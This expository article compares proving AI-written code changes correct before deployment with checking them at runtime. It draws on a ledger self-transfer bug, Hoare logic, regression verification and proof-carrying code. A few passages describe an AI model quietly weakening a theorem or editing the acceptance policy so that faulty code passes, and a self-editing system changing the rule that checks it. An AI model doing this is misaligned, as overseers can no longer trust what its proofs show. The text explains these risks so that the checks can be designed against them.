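# Proving AI-made code changes correct before deployment versus checking them while they run

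## Code changes by AI systems and the two kinds of assurance

A code change is an edit that replaces one version of a program with another. Most are small, such as a corrected formula, a faster lookup or an extra check on user input. For most of the history of software, a person wrote each change and, in careful organisations, another person read it before release. AI systems now write a large share of changes, at some companies most of them, and they write faster than people can read.

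Besides reading a code change, engineers can gain assurance about it in two main ways. They can prove before deployment that the new version has some precisely stated property. Or they can deploy it, have other programs check its behaviour as it runs, and go back to the old version when one of those programs detects a violation. Both methods are decades older than AI coding tools. The first comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that treats programs as mathematical objects. The second comes from the neighbouring field of runtime verification and from the practice of companies that update large online services many times a day.

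### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes the company's own engineering, reports some of the highest figures for AI-written code. Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. The increase still adds to the work of review, because bad lines take as long to read as good ones.

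Meta has seen the same trend on a larger codebase. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the size of a change grew by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. Together, these increases imply roughly three times as many new lines per developer as a year earlier.

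A striking example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to move all of it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors that Zig leaves to the programmer to prevent. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the move covered 535,496 lines of Zig, took 11 days and cost around $165,000, with one engineer supervising and about 64 copies of Claude running at peak. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

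The resulting change added 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need nearly twelve days to finish, which is longer than the code took to write. Sumner read a good deal of the new code side by side with the old, but relied mainly on reviews by other copies of Claude and on Bun's existing tests. At least two reviewers checked the work of each copy that wrote code. They saw only the change itself and were told to assume it was wrong. The test suite had more than a million individual checks and was written in a third language, so it worked on either version. Sumner merged the port once every test had passed on all six platforms.

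Nineteen known faults still got through, and the team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks identical in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig version had an assertion, a statement that some condition must hold at that point, containing a call that also registered a file for automatic refreshing. Zig runs that call in every build, but Rust's release builds omit `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. The developers' debug builds therefore worked, while the released program never registered the file and automatic refreshing broke for some projects.

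Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines of code, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. But the nineteen include only the faults people have found.

### Why human review falls behind

In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed change and accepts it, rejects it or asks for revisions. According to Adams and colleagues, review at Meta normally comes first, followed by automated tests and a gradual release. Engineers then watch the logs so they can quickly restore the earlier version if something breaks. The strain is at the review step, where the share of changes that reviewers get to within 24 hours has been falling, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting.

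Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Among those whose careers began before AI coding tools, 56% found it harder than before to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% found it easier. Developers were also much more likely to report a rise than a fall in oversized changes (60% against 13%) and in reviews less thorough than they wanted (47% against 19%). The gap was narrower for subtly incorrect code (40% against 26%). Reviewing is difficult partly because the nominal author may not understand the change either. One interviewee recalled asking an author to explain a piece of code and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

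These are reports of how the work feels. Records of what engineers did give a kinder picture. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton that covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, the number of proposed changes rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval by 56.1%. Reviewers spent longer on each change and left more comments, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. At these firms, then, review became slower and not laxer. (Woodruff points out that bug reports are a poor stand-in for outages, on which the paper has no data.)

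So "review no longer keeps pace" should mainly mean that the queue is growing, not that reviewers have given up. Hiring can't easily shorten the queue, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, and newcomers need time to learn it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) concludes that requiring a human to read every line limits the output of AI agents to the speed of human reading.

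Many firms also use AI to review code. GitHub, which hosts a great many software projects, reports that an AI agent takes part in more than one in five code reviews on its site. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% of whom worked at organisations that rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI review tools paid for the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

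AI review is useful but misses many bugs. Anthropic examined past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that a Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up than those who did not, perhaps because the overloaded ones were the first to try it. Meta goes further and lets an automated system called RADAR approve changes it rates as low-risk, including some that an AI wrote and no person read. Engineers later withdrew changes RADAR had approved a third as often as other changes. This is encouraging, but the comparison makes RADAR look better than it is because RADAR handles the changes least likely to fail.

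### Systems that edit themselves

A self-modification is a code change that a system makes to its own program. The Bun port came close to this. Claude Code, which Claude uses for much of its programming, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026, so Claude rewrote a layer of the software that its own tool runs on. However, Sumner started the work and decided to merge it.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes between who carries out a decision and who may change how the system decides. A learned model that chooses which items to drop from a cache may make thousands of choices a second, but it cannot change its own code, and people install and maintain it. Tan grades a system's autonomy by how much of its design an AI may revise unaided. The lowest grade covers settings ("self-tuning"), the next covers the code behind a fixed interface ("self-rewriting"), and the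 highest covers the overall architecture ("self-architecting"). In Tan's scheme, people decide what the system is for and what counts as correct at every grade.

In Tan's scheme, producing a new version and accepting it are separate decisions. The second depends on an acceptance rule, the condition that a proposed change must meet before it replaces the current version. For Bun, the rule was that every test had to pass and Sumner had to be satisfied. A system that modifies itself many times a day needs a rule that works without a person in Sumner's role. The rule must also stay in force after those changes, since a system free to edit all of its own code could edit the part that applies the rule.

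### A ledger that creates money

A fault does not need a million lines to hide in. Take a bank's ledger with a function that moves an amount x from a sender's account to a receiver's by subtracting and then adding:

```
balance[sender]   = balance[sender] - x
balance[receiver] = balance[receiver] + x
```

An AI system rewrites the function to read both balances before writing either. If the balances are in a database on another machine, fetching them together saves time.

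```
s = balance[sender]
r = balance[receiver]
balance[sender]   = s - x
balance[receiver] = r + x
```

The two versions give the same result when the accounts are different. If Ann has 100 and Ben has 50, a transfer of 30 from Ann to Ben leaves them with 70 and 80 in both versions. If Ann sends 30 to herself, the old version takes her balance from 100 down to 70 and back up to 100. The new version reads 100 twice, writes 70, and then overwrites the 70 with 130, so Ann gains 30 that no other account has lost.

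A reviewer could easily approve this change. Each line is right on its own, and the fault appears only when two names stand for the same account. What the new version breaks is a rule that probably nobody wrote down, because it seemed too obvious: a transfer must leave the sum of all balances unchanged. If bᵢ is the balance of account i before the transfer and b′ᵢ the balance after it, the rule is

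Σᵢ b′ᵢ = Σᵢ bᵢ

for every sender, receiver, amount and set of starting balances.

### Properties, proofs and runtime checkers

The sum rule is a property, meaning a precise statement about a program's behaviour that the program either satisfies or violates. "Transfers should be reliable" is not a property, since people could disagree about whether a given run had violated it. A specification is the set of properties that a program must have, written in a formal language, which is a notation with exact rules of meaning. The ledger's specification would need more than the sum rule, because a transfer function that did nothing would also keep the sum constant.

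To test a program before release, a tester picks an input, runs the program and compares the result with the right answer. The transfer from Ann to Ben would be a reasonable test, but the faulty version passes it. A test suite shows how the program behaves on the inputs it includes, so it catches the ledger's fault only if someone thinks of testing a transfer from an account to itself or a random generator happens to produce one.

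A formal proof is a machine-checkable derivation showing that a program has a property for every input the assumptions allow, including inputs nobody thought of. A program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the derivation. Its trusted core, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so a sound checker will reject every invalid proof an AI system produces, however many attempts it makes.

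The axioms of a derivation are the statements it takes for granted. Some are plain arithmetic. Others describe the machine and its surroundings, such as the assumption that memory returns the value last written to it, or that no second transfer touches the accounts halfway through the first. If that last assumption is false, even the old version of the ledger can lose or create money, despite a careful proof that it is correct. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold for the running system. It includes the axioms, the specification, the kernel and usually the compiler, which turns the program's text into machine instructions.

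Runtime checking begins after release, when real customers supply the inputs. Each run of a program produces a trace, which is its sequence of states or events. A runtime checker is a program that reads the trace and flags a violated property. For the ledger, it could add up all the balances after every transfer and compare the total with the previous one. It would flag nothing while customers paid one another, but it would flag the first transfer from an account to itself, just after that transfer had created the extra 30. Continuous runtime testing combines checkers of this kind with repeated tests on live traffic or on recorded traffic that engineers replay.

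Rollback follows a flag and restores the earlier version of the code. It does not by itself repair the data, so Ann keeps her extra 30 until somebody corrects her balance, and she may have spent it by then.

The rewritten ledger, a million-line port and a system that edits itself all raise the same question: what can a proof and a runtime checker each establish about the change, when, and on what assumptions?

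## What a proof of a code change establishes

A proof about a program needs a precise statement to prove, and the usual form for one is the Hoare triple. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation, which programmers now write as

{P} C {Q}

C is a piece of program. P, the precondition, describes the state before C runs, and Q, the postcondition, describes the state afterwards. The triple is true if every run of C that starts in a state satisfying P, and finishes, ends in a state satisfying Q. The ledger's sum rule becomes

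{Σᵢ bᵢ = S} transfer {Σᵢ bᵢ = S}

where S stands for whatever the balances added up to before the transfer.

### Hoare's rules

Hoare gave one axiom for assignments and a few rules for combining statements. The axiom derives an assignment's precondition from its postcondition by replacing the assigned variable with the right-hand side of the assignment. For example, if r must be less than 10 after `r = r - y`, then r − y must be less than 10 before it. One of the rules joins triples when the postcondition of one statement is the precondition of the next, so a prover can start from the desired result and work back through the program one statement at a time.

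Loops need one more idea, because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run. A loop invariant is a condition that holds before the loop starts and that each pass preserves. It therefore still holds when the loop ends, whether that takes two passes or two million. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

```
r = x
q = 0
while y <= r:
    r = r - y
    q = q + 1
```

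The invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves r + y × q unchanged. If the program divides 17 by 5, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) through (12, 1) and (7, 2) to (2, 3), and 17 = r + 5q at each step. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y, so q is then the quotient and r the remainder. In a ledger that processes a day's transfers in a loop, the sum rule can serve as the invariant.

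This proof doesn't rule out an infinite loop in the division program. If y is 0, each pass subtracts nothing and the loop never ends. The triple is still true because it covers only runs that finish. This weaker guarantee is called partial correctness. Total correctness also requires every run from a permitted state to finish. The usual way to prove this is to find a quantity that shrinks with each pass and can't shrink forever. Here r drops by at least 1 per pass as long as y is greater than 0, so total correctness needs y > 0 as a precondition. Hoare's rules don't cover termination. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1974) extends them to prove correctness and termination together. The difference matters for code changes because a transfer function that hangs on every call satisfies every possible partial-correctness triple about it.

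### The ledger proof

Let T be the total of all balances before a write, and let b[a] be the balance of account a. Writing a value v into account a replaces b[a] with v in the sum, so the new total is T − b[a] + v.

It is easy to prove that the old version of the transfer function preserves the total, T. Its first line subtracts x from b[sender], which lowers T by x. Its second line adds x to the current value of b[receiver], which raises T by x. The proof needs no separate case for when the sender and receiver are the same account.

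The new version first copies the balances into s and r, then writes s − x to the sender and r + x to the receiver. The proof works backwards from the goal, T = S. The last line writes r + x over b[receiver], so just before it the following must hold:

T − b[receiver] + r + x = S

The line before that writes s − x over b[sender]. This changes the total, and it may also change the receiver's balance, so let c be the receiver's balance after this write. Before the write, the requirement is

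T − b[sender] + (s − x) − c + r + x = S

The first two lines of the function set s to b[sender] and r to b[receiver]. After substitution most terms cancel, leaving

T − c + b[receiver] = S

The precondition gives T = S. What remains to prove is therefore

c = b[receiver]

The equation means that the write to the sender's account must not change the receiver's balance. If the accounts are different, the write doesn't change it, and that case is proved. If they are the same account, c is b[sender] − x while b[receiver] is b[sender], so the equation holds only when x is 0. For any other amount, the final total is S + x, which is why Ann gained an extra 30 by paying herself.

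The self-transfer case came up without anyone having to suspect it, because the rule for writing to an account requires the prover to work out what else the write might affect. (Hoare listed pointers, which let two names refer to one place in memory, among the features that would make proofs hard.) Automated provers do the same algebra and pass the remaining equation to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make it false. Here the solver would return a self-transfer with a non-zero amount, which can be used directly as a test case.

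The same fault let an attacker take about $8 million in cryptocurrency from the lending platform bZx in September 2020 by sending tokens from an account to itself. The token's transfer function had the same four steps in the same order as the rewritten ledger, and two audits had missed the problem, as Milo, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) recount in *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework*. One of the auditors, CertiK, traced it to an optimisation that copied balances into memory and kept using the copies after the stored balances had changed, according to CryptoGlobe's *DeFi Protocol bZx Loses 8 Million in Third Exploit* (2020). The same pattern caused a loss of about $1.65 million at another platform, Allbridge, in July 2026, as BlockSec's *~$39.5M Lost* (2026) explains.

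Milo and colleagues wrote the sum rule for the bZx token and used a tool to test it on randomly generated calls. The tool found the self-transfer, so random testing was enough to expose this fault once someone had written the right property. The function can be fixed by reading the receiver's balance after updating the sender's, but only a proof then shows that no other combination of inputs breaks the rule.

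A failed proof can also mean that the specification is wrong. Certora's *ERC20 Example*, a tutorial for a commercial prover, starts with a correct token and a plausible rule that a transfer lowers the sender's balance by the amount and raises the recipient's by the same amount. The prover rejects the rule with a counterexample in which the sender and recipient are the same. The code is right, since a self-transfer should change nothing, so the tutorial corrects the rule. Starcoin's *Verify Smart Contract*, a tutorial for a different prover, reaches the same counterexample and suggests either specifying the two cases separately or making the program refuse self-transfers. Only refusing self-transfers would fix the faulty ledger, where a self-transfer creates money.

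### Three claims about the new version

The ledger proof compares the new version with a specification. Most programs have no specification beyond a few scattered assertions, so regression verification uses the old version as the standard and tries to prove that the new one behaves the same way. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, modelled the idea on regression testing, in which testers run both versions on the same inputs and look for differences.

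Deciding whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent is impossible in general, but two versions of one program are closely related. *Regression verification*, by Godlin and Strichman, gives three reasons why proving two versions equivalent is often easier than proving that a program meets a specification. Nobody has to write down what the program should do, the problem splits naturally into pairs of matching functions, and loops come with a ready-made invariant, roughly that the two versions have agreed so far.

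The splitting works by hiding unchanged code. If a function is identical in both versions, the prover doesn't have to analyze its body. It can replace both copies with a single unknown function, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Strichman and Godlin hoped this would make the effort depend on the size of the change rather than the size of the program, which would suit a large codebase that receives thousands of small edits.

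Full equivalence is the wrong goal for a bug fix, however, since the point of a fix is to behave differently. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, set out a range of weaker goals. Write ⟦f⟧(x) for the set of results that finished runs of f can produce on input x. Full equivalence requires

⟦old⟧(x) = ⟦new⟧(x) for every x

so the two versions must also finish on the same inputs. Partial equivalence requires the equation only where the old version finishes. Conditional equivalence requires it only where the old version already satisfied some chosen property. Where the old version violated that property, the new one may do something else, and this is the room a bug fix needs.

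In their example, a function should make a box smaller in both dimensions, but the old code reduces only the width. The fix reduces the height too. A full comparison of the two versions reports this difference, but another part of the program calls the function and reads only the width, and a comparison restricted to the width finds no difference. To make such checks practical, Charalambous and colleagues have a language model propose a contract for the old function, consisting of a precondition, a postcondition and a list of the locations it may modify. A verifier then checks that the old code obeys the contract, and rejects the contract if it doesn't. On a public collection of C programs, their tool never declared two different versions equivalent, and it found nine pairs that the collection's makers had wrongly labelled as equivalent. Like partial correctness, however, the guarantee doesn't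 rule out a change that makes the new version hang where the old one finished.

AI models can now write equivalence proofs, at least for small programs. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs. In one pair, both programs draw a row of pixels from the Mandelbrot set. The optimised version keeps the squares of two variables, x and y, for reuse, and it resets x and y at the start of the next pixel rather than at the end of the current one.

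When asked for an explanation in ordinary prose, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the two programs equivalent but gave a faulty argument. It claimed, as an invariant, that x and y have the same values in both versions at the start of every pass through the outer loop. In a sample run, (x, y) is (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimised version at the start of the second pass. A reader could easily accept the explanation because its conclusion is true and most of its steps are sound, but a checker rejects the invariant. In its formal proof, Opus used an invariant with separate cases for the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the row, and the checker accepted it.

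Across all five models, the checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs written without feedback. When the models could see which steps had failed and revise them, acceptance rose to 80%, and for the two strongest models it exceeded 97%. The programs were short and written in two toy languages, and every pair was equivalent, so the figures may not carry over to production code.

Refinement asks for less than equivalence. The new version refines the old one if every result it can produce is one the old version could also have produced:

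⟦new⟧(x) ⊆ ⟦old⟧(x) for every x

For example, a program may be free to settle a day's transfers in any order, and the order can affect the outcome because some transfers may bounce for lack of funds. A new version that always settles the smallest transfer first is not equivalent to the old one, because some outcomes can no longer occur. But it is a refinement, because every outcome it can produce was already possible. If every possible outcome of the old program kept the sum of balances constant, every outcome of the new one does too. A program that never finishes has no results, so it would count as a refinement of any program unless the definition also required the new version to finish wherever the old one did.

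All three kinds of proof can catch the ledger fault, but each requires something different from its users. A proof against a specification catches it if the specification contains the sum rule. If the specification says only "the receiver's balance rises by x", a prover would accept the faulty version, which satisfies it on every input, and reject the correct old version. When Ann transfers 30 to herself, the faulty version raises her balance from 100 to 130, as the specification requires, while the old version correctly leaves it at 100.

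Regression verification catches the fault even if nobody has thought of the sum rule. The old version leaves Ann with 100 and the new one leaves her with 130, which is a counterexample to equivalence. Refinement also catches it, because the old function allows exactly one result for each input and 130 is not that result.

Both comparisons treat the old version's behaviour as correct, even where it is wrong. If the bZx token's faulty function had been the old version, an equivalence proof would have succeeded for a faithful copy and failed for the repair. Someone also has to decide whether each difference is a bug or an intended change, and Strichman and Godlin warn that one edit can produce an exponential number of differing examples. Regression verification therefore best suits optimisations and ports, which are supposed to change nothing that users can observe. Bun's move from Zig to Rust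 was such a port. An equivalence proof for it would have needed exact definitions of both languages, including the rule that Rust's release builds drop the contents of `debug_assert!`. With that rule included, the prover could not have shown the versions to be equivalent where the released program failed to register files.

### How a small edit breaks a large proof

The old ledger's proof took two steps, one for each write. The second step no longer applies to the rewritten function, because the value written to the receiver now comes from a copy that may be out of date. This is true even though the function still ends with a write to the sender and a write to the receiver, and the arithmetic looks much the same. The prover now needs an argument that covers two cases separately, which the old proof didn't have to do, and one of those cases fails.

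A change to a function can invalidate proofs about its callers only if the new version no longer satisfies the function's triple. The proof of a program that calls `transfer` relies on that triple, not on the code inside the function. Hoare saw this as a practical advantage because a programmer may replace any subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness. If the new `transfer` satisfies the old triple, proofs about payroll, refunds and everything else that calls it remain valid.

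Suppose instead that an AI system adds the precondition sender ≠ receiver to its rewrite. The four lines now verify unchanged. But the proof of every caller must show that it never passes the same account twice, and one of those callers may be in code that nobody has edited for years. *ProofCoder* (2026) notes that changing a specification can also force engineers to adapt or rebuild old proofs. Equivalence proofs face a similar problem. When a function changes, the prover can no longer hide its direct and indirect callers unless it first shows that the function's old and new versions are equivalent.

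Many broken proofs need very little repair. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested existing proofs on rewritten versions of the programs they were about. Of 142 failures the study classed as structural, 139 were eligible for a simple automatic repair that adds the name of a helper function to one step of the proof. The repair fixed 109 of those 139, typically by changing two tokens on one line. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, those written by AI models still worked after 43.0% of the rewrites, compared with 10.8% for the reference proofs, and differences in length did not explain the gap. The repair rate is weak evidence about harder cases, in which the reason the program works has changed and the proof needs a new idea.

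For those cases, researchers have begun giving the work to coding agents. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that repairs a compiler and then updates its correctness proofs to match, a task earlier tools left partly or wholly to people. Agents can also adapt proofs from one program to a related one. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher recalls asking Claude to use the proof of one compiler step as a model for proving a similar step. Claude completed a proof of roughly 7,800 lines in about four days. The researcher gave guidance but wrote none of the proof code.

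According to the same essay, a model may silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The added precondition sender ≠ receiver would be an example. The proof checker would correctly accept the proof, because the weaker theorem is true. Anyone who relies on a repaired proof therefore has to confirm that it still proves the original statement, which is much quicker than reading the proof.

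### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) shows how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted source. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations the program may perform and the conditions it must meet on entry and exit. The author writes the code and its loop invariants. A mechanical procedure then works backwards through the code, much as in the ledger proof, and produces a single formula, the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy.

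The author must prove this formula and send the proof with the code. The receiver recomputes the formula from the code that arrived, rather than trusting the author's version, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula. If it does, the program can run as often as needed without further safety checks.

This design makes tampering harmless. Altering the code in transit usually changes the formula too, so the old proof no longer fits. If the proof does still fit, the altered code also obeys the policy and is safe to run. The receiver doesn't need a signature or the sender's reputation. The code also runs faster without run-time safety checks. Necula tested the method on packet filters, small programs inside an operating system that select which network traffic an application receives. Hand-written machine code with proofs attached ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in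 the interpreted language that systems then used for safety.

The method relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding one can take a long search, while checking one means going through its steps in order. The search can be complicated and unreliable, because only the checker has to be right, and the checker can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system in which all the code that users had to trust, including the logic and the safety policy, came to fewer than 2,700 lines. At one line a second, a person could read that in 45 minutes, compared with nearly twelve days for the Bun port, and would have to read it only once, however many changes followed.

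AI systems fit the author's role well. They easily produce many attempts, some of them wrong in ways that are hard to see, and a receiver can't tell whether an attempt is correct from how much it trusts the model. *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture (Khachaturov, 2026), presents the arrangement as a new way to generate code, in which a person writes the specification, the AI supplies both program and proof, and the compiler checks the proof. Models also help find loop invariants, a step that held the method back. Necula called finding strong enough invariants the main difficulty in the general case, and doubted that this approach to producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size. In the Mandelbrot example, Opus found the invariants itself.

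The checker still has to be a separate program. A single false step makes a proof invalid, and when Wang and colleagues had models judge individual steps of their proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 steps that a solver could show to be false, or about one in fifteen.

A proof shows the receiver only that the code satisfies the policy. Necula's policy covered memory, requiring a program to read only valid locations and to leave data in the expected format if it finishes. The faulty ledger satisfies a policy of that kind because it reads and writes only real accounts and stores a proper number in each. It could arrive with a valid safety proof and still pay Ann 30 she is not owed. To stop it, the receiver would have to add the sum rule to the policy. Other requirements are harder to add. For example, Khachaturov names performance, usability and security against unknown attacks as properties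 that are difficult or impossible to state formally.

Proof-carrying code protects against a quietly weakened theorem because the receiver itself computes the formula to be proved. That protection disappears if the AI system that writes the code is also allowed to edit the policy. In the ledger example, the system could add sender ≠ receiver to the entry conditions and submit a valid proof for code that still contains the fault.

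## What AI-written proofs have achieved and what they cost

For decades, few programs had correctness proofs because specialists had to write them by hand. The standard example of the effort involved is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day of work per line of code (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). At that rate, the million lines of the Bun port would have taken about 2,300 person-years to verify.

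*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took less work, about three person-years. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Dafny is a programming language that uses automatic solvers for much of the proving. When a solver can't complete a proof, the programmer has to supply loop invariants and other hints, which most developers have never learned to do.

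Kleppmann argues that proofs are rare because, for most systems, they cost more than the bugs they would prevent. This is partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would reverse this and bring formal verification into the mainstream. Models were getting good at writing proofs, and their mistakes would do little harm because a proof checker rejects them. A specialist still had to guide the work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* similarly reports that Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but needed an expert to act as its project manager.

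By November 2026, Keles thought it hard to deny that AI had made formal verification mainstream (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026). Keles cites the number of new companies and the interest among people who build coding tools. These are evidence of attention, and most software still has no proof, but the price of producing one has clearly changed.

### Turning tests into theorems

The main evidence is an October 2026 study by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in the study, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

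Writing 123 specifications from scratch would have been a large job, so the researchers started from existing fuzz tests. A fuzzer runs a program on many random or altered inputs and checks for crashes. To fuzz a library, an engineer writes an entry point, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source libraries.

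An entry point is already most of a theorem. The fuzzer checks that the program survives each input it happens to try, and Claude had to prove that it survives all of them, up to a size limit:

for every input d smaller than 64 MB, program(d) exits normally

Here a normal exit means no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program may use at that point, and attackers often exploit such errors to take over a machine.

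No fuzzer could establish this theorem by trying every input. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ eight-byte inputs alone, and testing them at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

Like Necula's memory policy, the theorem is much weaker than full correctness, and the faulty ledger would satisfy it. But because a failed assertion counts as a failure, an engineer can put a stronger property into the entry point:

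```
before = sum(balance)
transfer(sender, receiver, x)
assert sum(balance) == before
```

In a ledger with a million accounts, a fuzzer that picked both accounts at random would try a self-transfer about once in a million runs. A prover can't skip that case, so the proof would fail there. But the assertion has to be in the compiled program. If the release build dropped it, as happened in the Bun port, the theorem would cover a program that never checks the sum.

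### From a failed proof to a patch

Claude's proofs are about machine instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, rather than the C source. Hoare's method still applies. The state consists of the processor's registers and memory, each instruction changes the state in a defined way, and each loop needs an invariant. Working on the compiled program also removes the need to trust the compiler, because any mistake it made is in the code that Claude has to prove safe.

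A small example, written as source code for readability, shows how a failed proof exposes a bug. Suppose a library searches an input of n bytes, numbered 0 to n − 1, for the quotation mark that ends a piece of text:

```
i = 0
while data[i] != '"':
    i = i + 1
```

Each read is safe only if i < n, so i < n has to be part of the invariant. To show that a pass through the loop preserves it, the prover must derive i + 1 < n from two facts: i < n, and byte i is not a quotation mark. This doesn't follow. If byte i is the last byte of the input, i + 1 equals n, and the next read goes past the end. The failed step therefore describes the input that causes the error, which is any text without a closing quotation mark. The patch is a new loop condition:

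```
while i < n and data[i] != '"':
```

The program checks i < n just before each read, so the missing step is now provable. Claude can then attempt the proof again on the patched program, and may get stuck somewhere else. Often the code is right but the invariant is too weak, and then the proof has to be fixed rather than the code. The cycle ends when the proof checker accepts a complete proof.

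The study's bugs were harder to find than the missing quotation mark, which an ordinary fuzzer would catch within seconds. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads the XML data format. Where Claude had to patch a library, the final theorem applies to the patched version, so it doesn't protect users of the old version until they update.

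### The size of the proofs and their limits

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs for all 239 entry points come to about 180 million lines. They are written in Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a tool for writing and checking formal proofs. For cJSON, a small library that reads the JSON data format, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C. That is 70 times the ratio for seL4, but the cJSON proof shows only that the library doesn't crash or misuse memory, while the seL4 proof establishes much more, namely that the kernel does what its specification requires.

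Part of the length comes from working on machine code. According to OpenNET, a binary in the study with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. 391 lines of C would normally compile to far fewer instructions, but a program that loads no outside code when it starts has to include its own copies of the standard functions it calls, and the proof has to cover those too.

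It would be absurd to ask a person to write or read proofs of this length, but AI-written proofs take computing time instead. For example, Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using Lean, another proof assistant. The proof has 13 million lines and took about six billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), or roughly 460 per line, including failed attempts. Before AI, a formal proof of another major result, the Feit-Thompson theorem, took people six years and about 150,000 lines. Proofs about programs contain less deep mathematics and more repetition, so they may take a quite different number of tokens per line.

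The no-crash theorems also hold only within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. According to OpenNET, the model excludes threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts) and faulty hardware. Library functions that no entry point reaches have no theorem. Most servers and personal computers use x86 or ARM chips, which the theorems don't cover. A bug that Claude fixed in the C source is gone on every processor, but a compiler error that affects only the x86 version could remain.

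Other groups are working on x86 directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two security firms believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover the whole run of an ordinary Linux program on x86, including the standard C library. The firms used AI models guided by experts. Leip describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code also proves properties of compiled code, according to TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026).

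A theorem about a compiled program applies only to that exact program. After even a one-line edit, someone has to compile the new version, adapt the proof and run the checker again. With AI this no longer takes years of expert work, but it may still take too long for an urgent fix.

### Seven planted bugs

The researchers also compared proof with testing directly by planting seven bugs in an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Random tests missed five of the bugs, and the proofs caught all seven.

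Proof got a perfect score because the specification was detailed enough to rule out all seven planted bugs. If a bug makes the interpreter violate its specification, the statement to be proved is false, and a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. Had the researchers planted a bug in the specification instead, the checker could have accepted a proof with the bug in place.

The poor score for random testing is evidence of a specific weakness rather than a weakness in testing generally. The experiment used only seven bugs, planted by people who were also developing the proof method. Random tests are weakest against bugs that need a rare combination of conditions, but a tester who suspects such a combination can write a test for it, and random tests did expose the bZx fault when given the right property to check. The experiment also doesn't cover runtime checkers, which run on real users'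 inputs rather than random ones.

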